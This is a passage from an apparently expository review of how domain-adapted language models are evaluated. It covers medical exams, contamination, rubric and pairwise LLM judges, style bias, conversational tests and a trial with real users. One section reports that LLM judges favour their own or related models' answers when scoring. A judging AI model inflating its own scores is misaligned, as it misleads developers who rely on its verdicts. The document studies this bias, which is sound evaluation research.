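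Continued pretraining showed a benefit after fine-tuning that it did not show with prompting alone. After the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on examples from each exam, the medical models won more than half of the comparisons and lost none, although they gained only 1.6 points on average. On clinical notes, nearly every comparison was a tie. Yano and Miwa (2025), in *Effect of Multilingual and Domain-adapted Continual Pre-training on Few-shot Promptability*, likewise report that a model can get worse at learning from examples in the prompt without losing its potential on the same task after fine-tuning. Continued pretraining on biomedical articles may therefore be more useful to a team that will fine-tune the model for one narrow task than to one that will use it without fine-tuning.

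Some of the medical models had training besides continued pretraining. Clinical-Camel-70B was also trained on conversations with a chatbot, and the three Med42 models in the extended study were trained on medical questions and answers. With no solved examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B beat its starting model on seven of the eight sets of clinical notes. But the starting model was a base model, which may not answer reliably without examples, so part of the advantage probably came from learning to respond in the expected form.

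### Why earlier papers had reported gains

Jeong, Garg and colleagues reproduced the optimistic results of earlier work by making their comparison less careful. With no solved examples in the prompt, the medical models significantly outperformed the models they were trained from in 9.4% of cases. When the researchers chose the prompt to suit only the medical model, used it for both models, and counted any higher score as a win, the share counted as wins rose to 70.5%.

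Small differences in prompt layout could change the results considerably. On the exams with three solved examples, Clinical-Camel-70B won none of its comparisons when each model had its own prompt, but it won 54.5% when both models used the prompt that suited Clinical-Camel. On one exam, the two chosen layouts differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer", though the solved examples could also differ.

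Many of the original papers also left out basic checks. Of the nine that introduced the medical models in the extended study, three did not compare their model with its starting model, and none tested whether the differences were statistically significant. Some compared models under different conditions. The Meditron paper, for instance, compared its 70-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on an exam's training questions, with Clinical-Camel-70B without that fine-tuning.

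Continued pretraining may also have added little new information. Most of the medical models trained on PubMed articles, and public collections used to pretrain general models often include the same articles.

A separate prompt search for each model makes the comparison fairer, but it takes time. Jeong and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes for each combination, so trying all 110 for one model on one exam would take 9 to 28 hours. A hospital that has already fixed its prompt also needs to know how both models perform with it. If the adapted model scores higher only with that prompt, rewriting the prompt for the starting model might bring the same benefit at far lower cost.

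### Where later studies do find gains

The German models of Doll and colleagues are the main counterexample. The paper gives standard errors, so it is possible to check roughly how secure the models' gains are. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score rose by 5.8 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(1.68² + 1.62²) ≈ 2.3 points,

so the gain is about two and a half times its standard error and unlikely to be chance. The gain for Mistral-7B is just as secure. The 24-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.2, which would probably have counted as a tie in the tests by Jeong and colleagues.

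The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text, of which less than 1% was medical. The table shows accuracy before any merging.

| Further training | Anatomy | Clinical knowledge | College medicine | MedQA in German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 50.2% | 59.1% |
| Random German text | 56.3% | 75.5% | 61.9% | 53.2% | 61.7% |
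| Medical German text | 62.2% | 76.6% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 64.9% |

Random text produced nearly half of the average gain, and on MedQA it did as well as medical text. Part of the gain seems to have come from more training on German, so an English-speaking hospital should not expect the same improvement from a corpus of the same size.

The training text also differed. Doll and colleagues filtered theirs from a broad web collection, whereas most of the models Jeong and colleagues tested had trained on English research articles that their starting models may already have seen. German medical text was probably much rarer in the original pretraining. BioMistral-7B, adapted mainly on English articles, scored lower than Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on three of the four German tests, although the Instruct model is newer than the one BioMistral started from.

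Gains also depend on the starting model. The two 7-billion-parameter German models gained far more than the 24-billion-parameter one, and BioMistral beat a weak starting model in the English comparisons. Both results fit the idea that adaptation helps most when the starting model has learned little about the subject. Merging added little to the German exam scores, but *Is Biomedical Specialization Still Worth It* (Mannion, Macaire and colleagues, 2026) reports that it sometimes improved performance on the specialised tasks, as well as limiting the loss of general ability.

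Doll and colleagues did not search for the best prompt for each model, and the gains might shrink if they did. MedQA was also machine-translated, and the college medicine test is known to contain many wrongly labelled answers. The merged version of the 24-billion-parameter model scored 3 points higher than its starting model on the exams, so exam scores alone would have favoured releasing it, but GPT-4.1-mini preferred the starting model's written answers.

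### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can distort a comparison in either direction. Questions in the domain corpus inflate the adapted model's score. But if the starting model's original pretraining data included the exam, its score is already too high, which leaves the adapted model less room to improve.

Suppose a model correctly answers half of a 200-question exam before training, and the domain corpus contains 20 of the questions with their answers. If the model already got 10 of those 20 right and memorises the other 10 during training, its score rises by 5 percentage points. That is close to the German Qwen model's gain, but the model in this example may have learned nothing it could use on a new question.

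Held-out perplexity may not reveal that test data overlaps with the pretraining data. *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models*, an ICML 2026 study, tested this with models that learn from amino-acid sequences instead of text. The task was to find known structural or functional units in those sequences. The researchers kept the model design and computing budget fixed and varied only how much of the test data overlapped with the pretraining data. More overlap made the models substantially better at finding the units in the test set, but training loss, validation perplexity and scores on a separate validation set barely changed.

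Text models may behave differently, but the experiment is a reason not to treat a normal perplexity as evidence that the test questions were absent from the training data. For a company's own manuals, the safest test is a set of new questions that staff write after the corpus is fixed and keep out of every training source. The questions can still cover facts in the manuals, since the training is meant to teach those facts.

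### What an exam question leaves out

Even a new, carefully marked exam question tests only part of what a user needs, because it normally supplies every fact needed to answer it. A pharmacist may ask for the dose of a blood thinner without giving the patient's kidney function, and the best reply is to ask how well the kidneys are working. A model that always picks the most likely option gets no practice at asking for missing facts, and its exam score doesn't suffer if it can't.

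Multiple-choice questions also do not require the model to write an answer. A model advising on a replacement for ramipril may have to name the drug, give a starting dose and say which blood tests the patient needs. It could choose losartan from the list and still get the dose wrong when asked to write the advice. Removing the options makes the test harder, but if the reference answer is only "losartan", a program that checks replies against it could accept one with a dangerous dose.

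Ordinary marking also discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. With one mark for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one, guessing among four options earns 0.25 marks on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A developer can change this by subtracting w marks for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)w on average, so it beats abstaining only when

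p > w / (1 + w).

With w = 1/3, blind guessing among four options scores zero on average. If a hospital considers a wrong answer four times as bad as a correct one is good, it can set w = 4, and the model should then answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Such a rule works only if the model writes its answers, because a program that picks the most probable letter always records an answer, even when the model would have written "I don't know".

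## Judging written answers

Written answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers, which a program can mark by checking the letter chosen, because a written answer can be correct in one sentence and dangerous in the next. Developers usually grade written answers by picking the better of two, checking each against a list of requirements, or having experts rate them.

### Preferences, checklists and expert ratings

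In a pairwise comparison, a judge reads a request and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge is usually another language model, called an LLM judge. The method needs no reference answer and costs little enough to repeat thousands of times.

The developer then has to turn many separate verdicts into one score per model. The Bradley-Terry model does this by giving each model i a positive strength sᵢ and assuming that

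P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

A program finds the strengths that make the actual verdicts most probable. A model with a strength of 2 should beat a model with a strength of 1 in two thirds of comparisons. This formula has no room for ties, so Roger Davidson extended it in 1970:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ + ν√(sᵢsⱼ))

P(tie) = ν√(sᵢsⱼ) / (sᵢ + sⱼ + ν√(sᵢsⱼ)),

where ν sets how common ties are. With strengths of 2 and 1 and ν = 1, the stronger model wins 45% of the time, loses 23% and ties 32%. It still wins twice as often as it loses, and ties become more likely as the strengths get closer.

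These strengths measure only how often the judge prefers one model to another. If both answers give the same wrong dose, the judge can choose between them only on other grounds, such as wording, and one model may still win.

A checklist or rubric replaces the overall choice with separate yes-or-no criteria. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes as 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians in 60 countries. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

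Suppose a rubric for a question about a blood thinner awards 8 points for the correct dose, 5 for mentioning kidney function and 3 for listing signs of bleeding. An answer that meets only the last two criteria scores 8 out of 16, or 0.5, whether it gives no dose or a tenfold overdose. The rubric separates these two answers only if it also deducts points for an overdose.

Experts can notice errors that a checklist omits, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined physicians' verdicts on whether answers met the benchmark's criteria. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians had graded the answer, so most disagreements were one against one. Differences between physicians and between criteria left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. A hospital that relies on one clinician's ratings therefore can't tell how much of the result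 comes from that clinician.

### Preference rises before exam scores

In their second study, Doll and colleagues trained eight instruction-tuned Qwen models for a single pass over 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. Four came from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and four from Qwen3, with 0.6 to 8 billion. Most studies of adaptation test a model only before and after training, but they saved 18 checkpoints of each model, more closely spaced early in training, and merged every checkpoint with its starting model before testing it.

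The researchers tested each merged checkpoint on four German medical exams and 216 machine-translated medical prompts. GPT-5-mini compared the checkpoint's answers with the starting model's, in random order and without a reference answer. It was told to judge correctness, clarity, completeness and relevance. The researchers used Davidson's formula to combine the verdicts into a score, where 0.5 means parity with the starting model.

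Preference scores typically levelled off after 2 to 3 billion tokens, at 0.61 to 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and 0.53 to 0.64 for Qwen3. Exam accuracy rose more gradually. To compare the speeds, Doll and colleagues fitted each set of scores with the curve

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ)),

where x is the number of tokens seen, y₀ the score at the start, A the level the score approaches, and τ a measure of how slowly it gets there. The curve has made 90% of its total gain when x = τ · ln 10. They discarded models whose scores the curve fitted poorly.

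| Measure | Median tokens to reach 90% of the gain | Models with a usable curve |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score | 1.7 billion | 8 of 8 |
| Change in the tokens used | 1.9 billion | 5 of 8 |
| Exam accuracy | 3.5 billion | 6 of 8 |

If a model matched both the preference and the exam medians, a developer who stopped training after 1.7 billion tokens would get 90% of the gain in preference but only about 67% of the gain in exam accuracy (1 − 10^(−1.7/3.5)). The preference score would give little sign that about a third of the gain in exam accuracy was missing.

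To find out what the early gains consisted of, Doll and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, engagement, depth and factuality. In the Qwen2.5 family, helpfulness, clarity and engagement rose quickly and then levelled off, and depth did the same to a lesser extent. Factuality kept rising until the end of training, most clearly in the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The Qwen3 scores changed much less. The researchers conclude that the early gains in preference came largely from style.

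When asked directly about factuality, GPT-5-mini could apparently detect the later factual improvement, but its choices between whole answers no longer reflected it. A separate factuality score is therefore useful, even though the judge can recognise errors only in facts it has learned. It is somewhat reassuring that the factuality scores in this study broadly followed the exam curves.

The researchers also ran a check that did not need a judge. They counted how often each token appeared across all of a checkpoint's answers and compared the result with the starting model's, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two models use every token equally often and 1 if they have no tokens in common. Most of the change came within the first 2 billion training tokens, so the models' choice of words did settle early. But a wrong dose would barely change the divergence, just as it would barely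 change the average loss, so the divergence is almost no use for measuring accuracy.

Doll and colleagues also ran every checkpoint on 180 HealthBench conversations, 29 originally in German and 151 machine-translated. At the end of training, GPT-5-mini rated seven of the eight adapted models above their starting models, but only two scored higher on HealthBench. Qwen2.5 7B rose from about 0.155 to 0.18, and the smallest Qwen3 model from about 0.01 to between 0.02 and 0.05. These two also had the clearest exam gains. This suggests that the physicians' criteria gave more weight to facts than to style, but the changes are small for a test of 180 conversations, and the researchers treat them only as a rough indication.

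The difference in speed is also uncertain. Only six models had usable curves for both preference and exam accuracy, and preference rose faster in five of them. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each difference, gave p = 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper also gives p = 0.11 for a sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, but that is the one-sided value, and the two-sided value is 0.22.

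All eight models belong to related families from one developer, and the study covers one field in one language. No medical expert read the answers. Doll and colleagues chose GPT-5-mini as the judge because its verdicts on 100 pairs agreed well with those of GPT-5.4, a stronger model from the same company. This agreement shows that the two models judge alike, but both could be making the same mistakes about German medical advice.

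These doubts matter when people use a preference score to decide which model to buy hardware for. Adaptation raised Qwen2.5 7B's score against the unadapted 14-billion-parameter model from 0.26 to 0.46, close to parity. A hospital could reasonably choose the smaller model on that basis, but if much of the rise came from style, that model may still be further behind on facts than 0.46 suggests.

### Finding the step that fails

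Preference scores can't show why a model gets an answer wrong. In *Is Micro Domain-Adaptive Pre-Training Effective for Real-World Operations?*, Tsunokake, Koreeda and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of wrong answers in a model they adapted to JP1, Hitachi's software for managing IT systems. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 193 documents, mostly manuals and release notes, totalling about 18 million tokens, mixed with a larger amount of general Japanese text. They then fine-tuned the model on 12,305 question-answer pairs that a version of GPT-4 had written from the manuals.

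The test consisted of ten real customer questions that had been too hard for the service desk. The model answered each one ten times. After interviewing a JP1 expert, the researchers wrote one or more checklists for each question, with an average of 2.6 conditions per checklist. An answer passed if it met every condition on any one of that question's checklists. The best adapted model passed 39% of the time.

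Tsunokake and colleagues divide answering into three steps. In one of their examples, a customer wants a single command that shows how many jobs finished normally the previous day. The model first has to recall that the "ajsreport" command prints performance reports and that certain counters record jobs that ended normally. It then has to work out that the customer should print the previous day's report and read those counters. Finally, it has to write this up as an answer.

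To find out which step fails, the researchers carried out some of the work for the model by adding ideal results to the prompt.

| Added to the prompt | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Recall the facts, reason from them and write the answer |
| The relevant passages from the manuals | Reason from the facts and write the answer |
| The correct conclusions | Write the answer |

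If giving the model the passages raises its success rate, it was having trouble recalling them. If also giving it the conclusions raises the rate further, it was having trouble reasoning from the facts. Any remaining failures come from writing the answer.

After three passes over the documents, the adapted model did as well without help as the starting model did when given the relevant passages. Giving the adapted model the conclusions raised its success rate considerably, but not to 100%, so it struggled with both reasoning and writing. GPT-4o passed more than 90% of the time when given the conclusions.

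Tsunokake and colleagues infer that a strong model would be good enough if it could recall the facts and reason from them. The test can't establish this, because some of the conclusions given to the model were practically the answer. In a pilot, GPT-4 answered seven of the ten questions correctly using the conclusions. For the other three, the researchers added guidance on how to construct the answer. Part of the high success rate at this stage therefore comes from instructions that no customer would supply.

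The researchers also tried less fine-tuning and leaving out the general Japanese text. Both changes improved perplexity on the relevant manual passages, at least slightly, but made the model worse at writing answers from the correct conclusions, so a developer choosing between these models by perplexity would have picked a worse one.

The 39% figure is uncertain because the 100 answers cover only ten questions. A model that always solved four of them and never solved the other six would pass 40% of the time however many answers it wrote. Treating the result as four successes in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%.

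The checklist judge was the unadapted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so it was marking answers from a model derived from it. In a preliminary check, it disagreed with a JP1 expert on only three of 100 answers. But it checked only for required information and did not penalise false statements. The experts' ratings of answers to 20 questions, including the original ten, show that this omission matters.

| Model | Not useful | Useful, but contains misinformation | Very useful, needs some changes | Usable as it stands |
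|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Starting model with retrieval | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Adapted model | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The adapted model gave useful answers to ten of the 20 questions, compared with seven for retrieval and eight for GPT-4o. With so few questions, a lead of two or three answers could easily be due to chance. Nine of the adapted model's ten useful answers also contained misinformation. On the ten questions that had checklists, the experts rated four of its answers as not useful and the other six as useful but containing misinformation. The checklist judge had passed 39% of the model's answers to the same questions.

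The German and Japanese studies suggest that an adapted model can sound expert before it has learned much more, and can recall facts that it can't reason with. A support model with both problems might use the right terms and name a real command, but recommend a procedure that doesn't work. A developer can tell the two problems apart by putting the relevant manual page in the prompt. If the answer becomes correct, the model had not learned the page or could not recall it. If the answer is still wrong, more training on manuals is unlikely to help.

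### Whether rubrics remove the bias towards style

An earlier paper, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), also found that LLM judges favoured style. It asked them for an overall preference and separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The style scores correlated perfectly with the overall scores, while safety scores were nearly identical for most models.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that the bias could also disadvantage models trained on text with little Markdown, the markup that chat assistants use for headings and lists. Court opinions and scanned manuals contain hardly any. An adapted model might therefore lose comparisons because its answers are plainly formatted, though it might also win some because it has picked up the right medical phrasing.

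Telling a model judge to consider style doesn't necessarily reduce its style bias. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a small model judging research ideas had a measured style bias of 0.64, which rose to 0.75 when the prompt made it consider style.

Rubrics should do better because each criterion covers one thing. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* on 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing a convincing falsehood. They measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half. On the hardest pairs, highly specific rubrics achieved 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the criteria that checked specific facts lowered this to 0.662 and raised ties from 3.6% to 39%.

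| Rubric | Correct answer scored higher | Tie | False answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| Without the fact-checking criteria | 47% | 39% | 14% |

The criteria that check facts therefore account for most of a rubric's ability to tell correct answers from false ones. Even with these criteria, the false answer beat the correct one in almost one in five hard pairs, although the program that wrote the rubrics had access to the knowledge behind the correct answers.

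Farrow and colleagues then planted single errors in otherwise unchanged answers and scored both versions with the rubrics of HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. The errors often left the score unchanged. In one example, an answer with a dose a hundred times too high got almost the same score as the safe original. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample of the planted errors, and in about 80% of their verdicts they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The rubrics worked best when they named the fact to check and worst on errors that their writers had not anticipated. The pharmacist's model described at the start could easily pass a rubric like this.

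Judges also have trouble noticing what an answer leaves out. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three judges, including GPT-5-mini, which Doll and colleagues used. On 540 answers that clinicians had checked for harmful omissions, the best result was 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The judges did no better when they applied checklists question by question, scoring 0.50 to 0.51. They did somewhat better on HealthBench, reaching 0.66, but another model had decided which of those answers were complete. When a judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases.

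Some of the remaining problems come from the form of the rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports that rubric-based scoring generally picked the better of two answers less often when the worse one was longer or used Markdown. When the judge chooses from a list of graded descriptions, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing the order of the list altered which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. Yes-or-no criteria don't need such a list, but *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which others it grades at the same time.

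Grading each criterion separately avoids this interference, but it may slightly increase judges' tendency to favour their own answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this with instructions that a program could check, such as "no commas". Self-preference was much weaker with rubrics than in pairwise comparisons. On HealthBench, GPT-5 still gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than its usual strictness would predict, measured against the majority verdict of five other judges, and one small Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 more. Some judges also favoured related models, so a developer who adapts a Qwen model has reason to avoid a Qwen judge. Using several judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

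A weak judge may hardly use the rubric. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a model write one answer that met a HealthBench criterion and one that violated it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, acting as judge, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers reversed the criterion and kept the answer, the judge changed its verdict in 16.8% to 32.2% of cases. Some of the answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. Bagaria and colleagues say model capacity is not the problem, but these tests used a single small judge, so they can't rule out capacity as the cause.

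*Health-SCORE* (2026) also provides evidence that results stay stable with a stronger judge. It repeated a HealthBench comparison with o3 as the judge instead of GPT-4.1 and reached the same conclusions. One system's accuracy score, for example, was 0.650 with o3 and 0.644 with GPT-4.1. But both judges come from OpenAI and used the same criteria, so both could miss an error that the rubric doesn't cover.

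Rubrics reduce the influence of style mainly when they state the correct fact. A judge given the criterion "Gives an appropriate dose" has to decide which dose is appropriate, but if the criterion states the dose, the judge only has to check that the answer matches. Farrow and colleagues found that adding criteria for known types of error improved detection, and that checking answers against retrieved sources caught some errors the rubrics missed. Both methods also flagged some of the original answers, so someone still has to review what they flag.

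A developer can test a rubric before relying on it. For example, a pharmacist could change one dose in each of 50 good answers, and the judge could then score both versions using the rubric. If the score falls for only 30 of the 50, the rubric misses 40% of such errors, and a high score from it is weak evidence that a model's doses are safe.

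## Testing in conversation and with real users

Graders can use a rubric to catch a wrong dose only if the question gives enough information to determine the right one. Real users leave out facts that matter, and they may misread or ignore the reply. In interactive testing, evaluators look for these problems by having the model exchange several messages with a person or simulated user, or work in a tool environment that responds to its actions.

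### From an exam question to a conversation

A medical exam question might read: "A man of 45 has had pain in his lower back and both legs for three days. Since this morning his groin has been numb and he has had trouble passing urine. What should happen next?" The options are stretching exercises, physiotherapy, an X-ray and an emergency MRI scan. The numbness and urinary trouble suggest pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine, so the answer is the emergency scan. A model trained on medical textbooks will probably get this right.

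Suppose the same man opens a chat, writes that he hurt his back moving a sofa, and asks for some exercises. He leaves out the numbness because it embarrasses him, and the urinary trouble because he doesn't connect it with his back. The model asks how long the pain has lasted and whether it runs down his legs, and he answers truthfully. It then tells him that he probably has sciatica, suggests three stretches, and recommends seeing a doctor if the pain lasts more than a few weeks. This advice is reasonable for the symptoms he described, but the model should have asked about numbness and urination.

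Even if the man mentions later that he has hardly been to the toilet all day, the conversation could still go wrong. The model may stick with sciatica and attribute this to his painkillers. Or it may mention nerve compression at the end of a long list of possible causes, and he may choose the one that lets him stay at home.

### When the model has to ask

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRAFT-MD, a test that turns exam cases into conversations between a patient and the model being tested. Another language model plays the patient, answering in everyday language from a full written case. The tested model is instructed to ask about symptoms, medical history, medication and family history until it is confident of a diagnosis. A third model checks that diagnosis against the correct one, and medical experts review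 a sample of the dialogues.

The researchers used 2,000 cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They compared four ways of presenting each case: the full text, a conversation, the patient's first description with no follow-up questions, and a one-paragraph summary of what the patient had revealed in the conversation. The table shows accuracy when the model chose its diagnosis from four options.

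| Model | Full case | Conversation | First description only | Summary of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 52.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 43.5% | 50.7% |
| Mistral-7B (version 2) | 63.7% | 42.6% | 44.8% | 51.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 39.5% | 31.9% | 30.4% | 33.5% |

GPT-4 lost 19.3 points in conversation and regained 4.2 when it received the summary. The summary contained only what the patient had revealed, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from facts GPT-4 never drew out, although the summary may also have dropped some details. Mistral-7B regained 8.7 of the 21.1 points it lost, which suggests it had more trouble combining facts it already had. Its follow-up questions didn't help, since it did slightly better with the first description alone.

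Accuracy was much lower without the four options. GPT-4 diagnosed 48.6% of cases correctly from the full text and 26.4% in conversation. Both 7-billion-parameter models diagnosed only 6.6% correctly in conversation. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the same method to neurosurgery board questions and also found that accuracy fell in conversation.

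Memorisation could explain part of the drop. Many of the cases come from public exams, and a model that had memorised a case would lose that advantage once the text became a dialogue. Johri and colleagues found no overlap between the cases and GPT-4's training data, but their method can miss it. The models they tested are now old, and none had been adapted to medicine.

### When the facts arrive late

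Models can also perform worse in conversation even when the user eventually supplies every fact. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting 600 complete requests into pieces. In one example, a maths problem about making 60 snowballs while some melt becomes five short messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, revealing at most one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 general models, none of them domain-adapted.

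As a control, they also put all the pieces into a single message. The table shows the scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models tested. Each task has its own scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Original request | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
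| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Scores fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks when the models received the pieces one at a time. When they received the same pieces in a single message, they kept about 95% of the original score, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The models did worse one piece at a time even though they could try several times, with the conversation ending as soon as they gave a correct answer.

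Laban and Hayashi attribute the problem partly to models filling in missing details with assumptions, proposing full solutions too early, and then building on their own wrong attempts when new facts arrived. The models also gave too little weight to messages from the middle of the conversation. The two reasoning models did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

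The researchers ran each conversation ten times to separate aptitude, a model's 90th-percentile score on a request, from unreliability, the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Suppose two models each succeed 60% of the time on a set of pass-or-fail requests. One always solves the same 60% of requests and never solves the others, so its average aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The other solves every request in six of ten conversations, so both figures are 100. In the experiment, splitting the requests lowered aptitude by 16% and more than doubled unreliability.

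Aptitude is a generous measure, so that result can overstate how much of their ability the models kept. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in only two of ten conversations still gets full marks for aptitude. A user who has just one conversation doesn't know whether it will be one of the two that succeed.

Laban and Hayashi acknowledge that revealing one fact per message is artificial. But in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two messages made results unreliable. Setting the temperature to zero did not solve the problem. Repeating all earlier facts with each new message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, still far below the 93.0 it scored on complete requests.

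Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the drop comes from a gap between what users mean and how the model interprets their requests, not from a lack of capability, and they report a method that substantially reduces the drop in several models. Either explanation gives developers a reason to test how a model handles incomplete requests. The 39% figure is for models from 2025 and earlier, and may not hold for newer ones.

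### A trial with the public

Both of those experiments used simulated users. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested real people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's.

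Participants read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought relevant. Each group of participants gave 600 responses. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

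| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best action less than 44.2% of the time. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

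On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases on average. When talking to participants, they did so in about 69%, and the participants then named one in less than 34.5% of their own answers. The larger drop therefore came after the models had replied. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were right. Participants were therefore only slightly better at picking the right condition than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

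The scoring may exaggerate the gap, because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition. A model that listed many conditions would have had an advantage over a participant who listed one.

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. One pair of conversations closely resembles the invented case of the man with back pain. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario were signs of a bleed around the brain. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

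The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and gave Australia's emergency number, although the participants were in the UK. Some participants noticed errors and steered the conversation back to a correct conclusion.

Exam scores poorly predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model answered over 80% of the questions for a scenario correctly, but fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the scenario right.

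The participants were acting out symptoms, so they lacked a real patient's fear and knowledge of how the illness felt. The scenarios covered common conditions. The models date from 2024, and none was domain-adapted. Bean and colleagues expect specialised models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better.

### Simulated users as a substitute

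Simulated users are attractive because they are fast. Johri and colleagues estimate that CRAFT-MD can run 10,000 conversations in two to three days, plus 15 to 16 hours of expert review. They estimate that the same work with people would take about 500 hours of playing patients and 650 hours of review.

Bean and colleagues checked whether simulated users would have predicted their results. They replaced the participants with GPT-4o, gave it a scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the best action 57.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the people who used models. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for those people.

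The simulation was too optimistic by such different amounts across scenarios that it barely showed which ones were difficult. When the simulated patients' score for the best action was 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, the real participants' score was only about 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated.

The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of model and scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did. More conversations with the same simulated patient would therefore have revealed little about how different people would fare.

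A developer can make a simulated user less helpful, for instance by telling it to mention a symptom such as numbness only if the model asks about it directly. If someone writes 50 cases with one hidden fact each, a program can count how often the adapted model and the starting model ask about it. This is a fair and inexpensive way to compare one skill, but it covers only the omissions the developer has thought of. Testing with people is needed to find the others and to see what users do with the advice.

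Testing with people may also cost less than the estimate for 10,000 conversations suggests, because a developer rarely needs so many. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total, not counting the doctors' time, fees and staff. A hospital comparing two models would need about 390 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 43% to 53%. Another option is a remote version of the structured clinical examination that medical schools use, with people playing the patients. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* describes one that assessed a model's history-taking, diagnosis, management, communication and empathy.

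### How far the findings apply to adapted models

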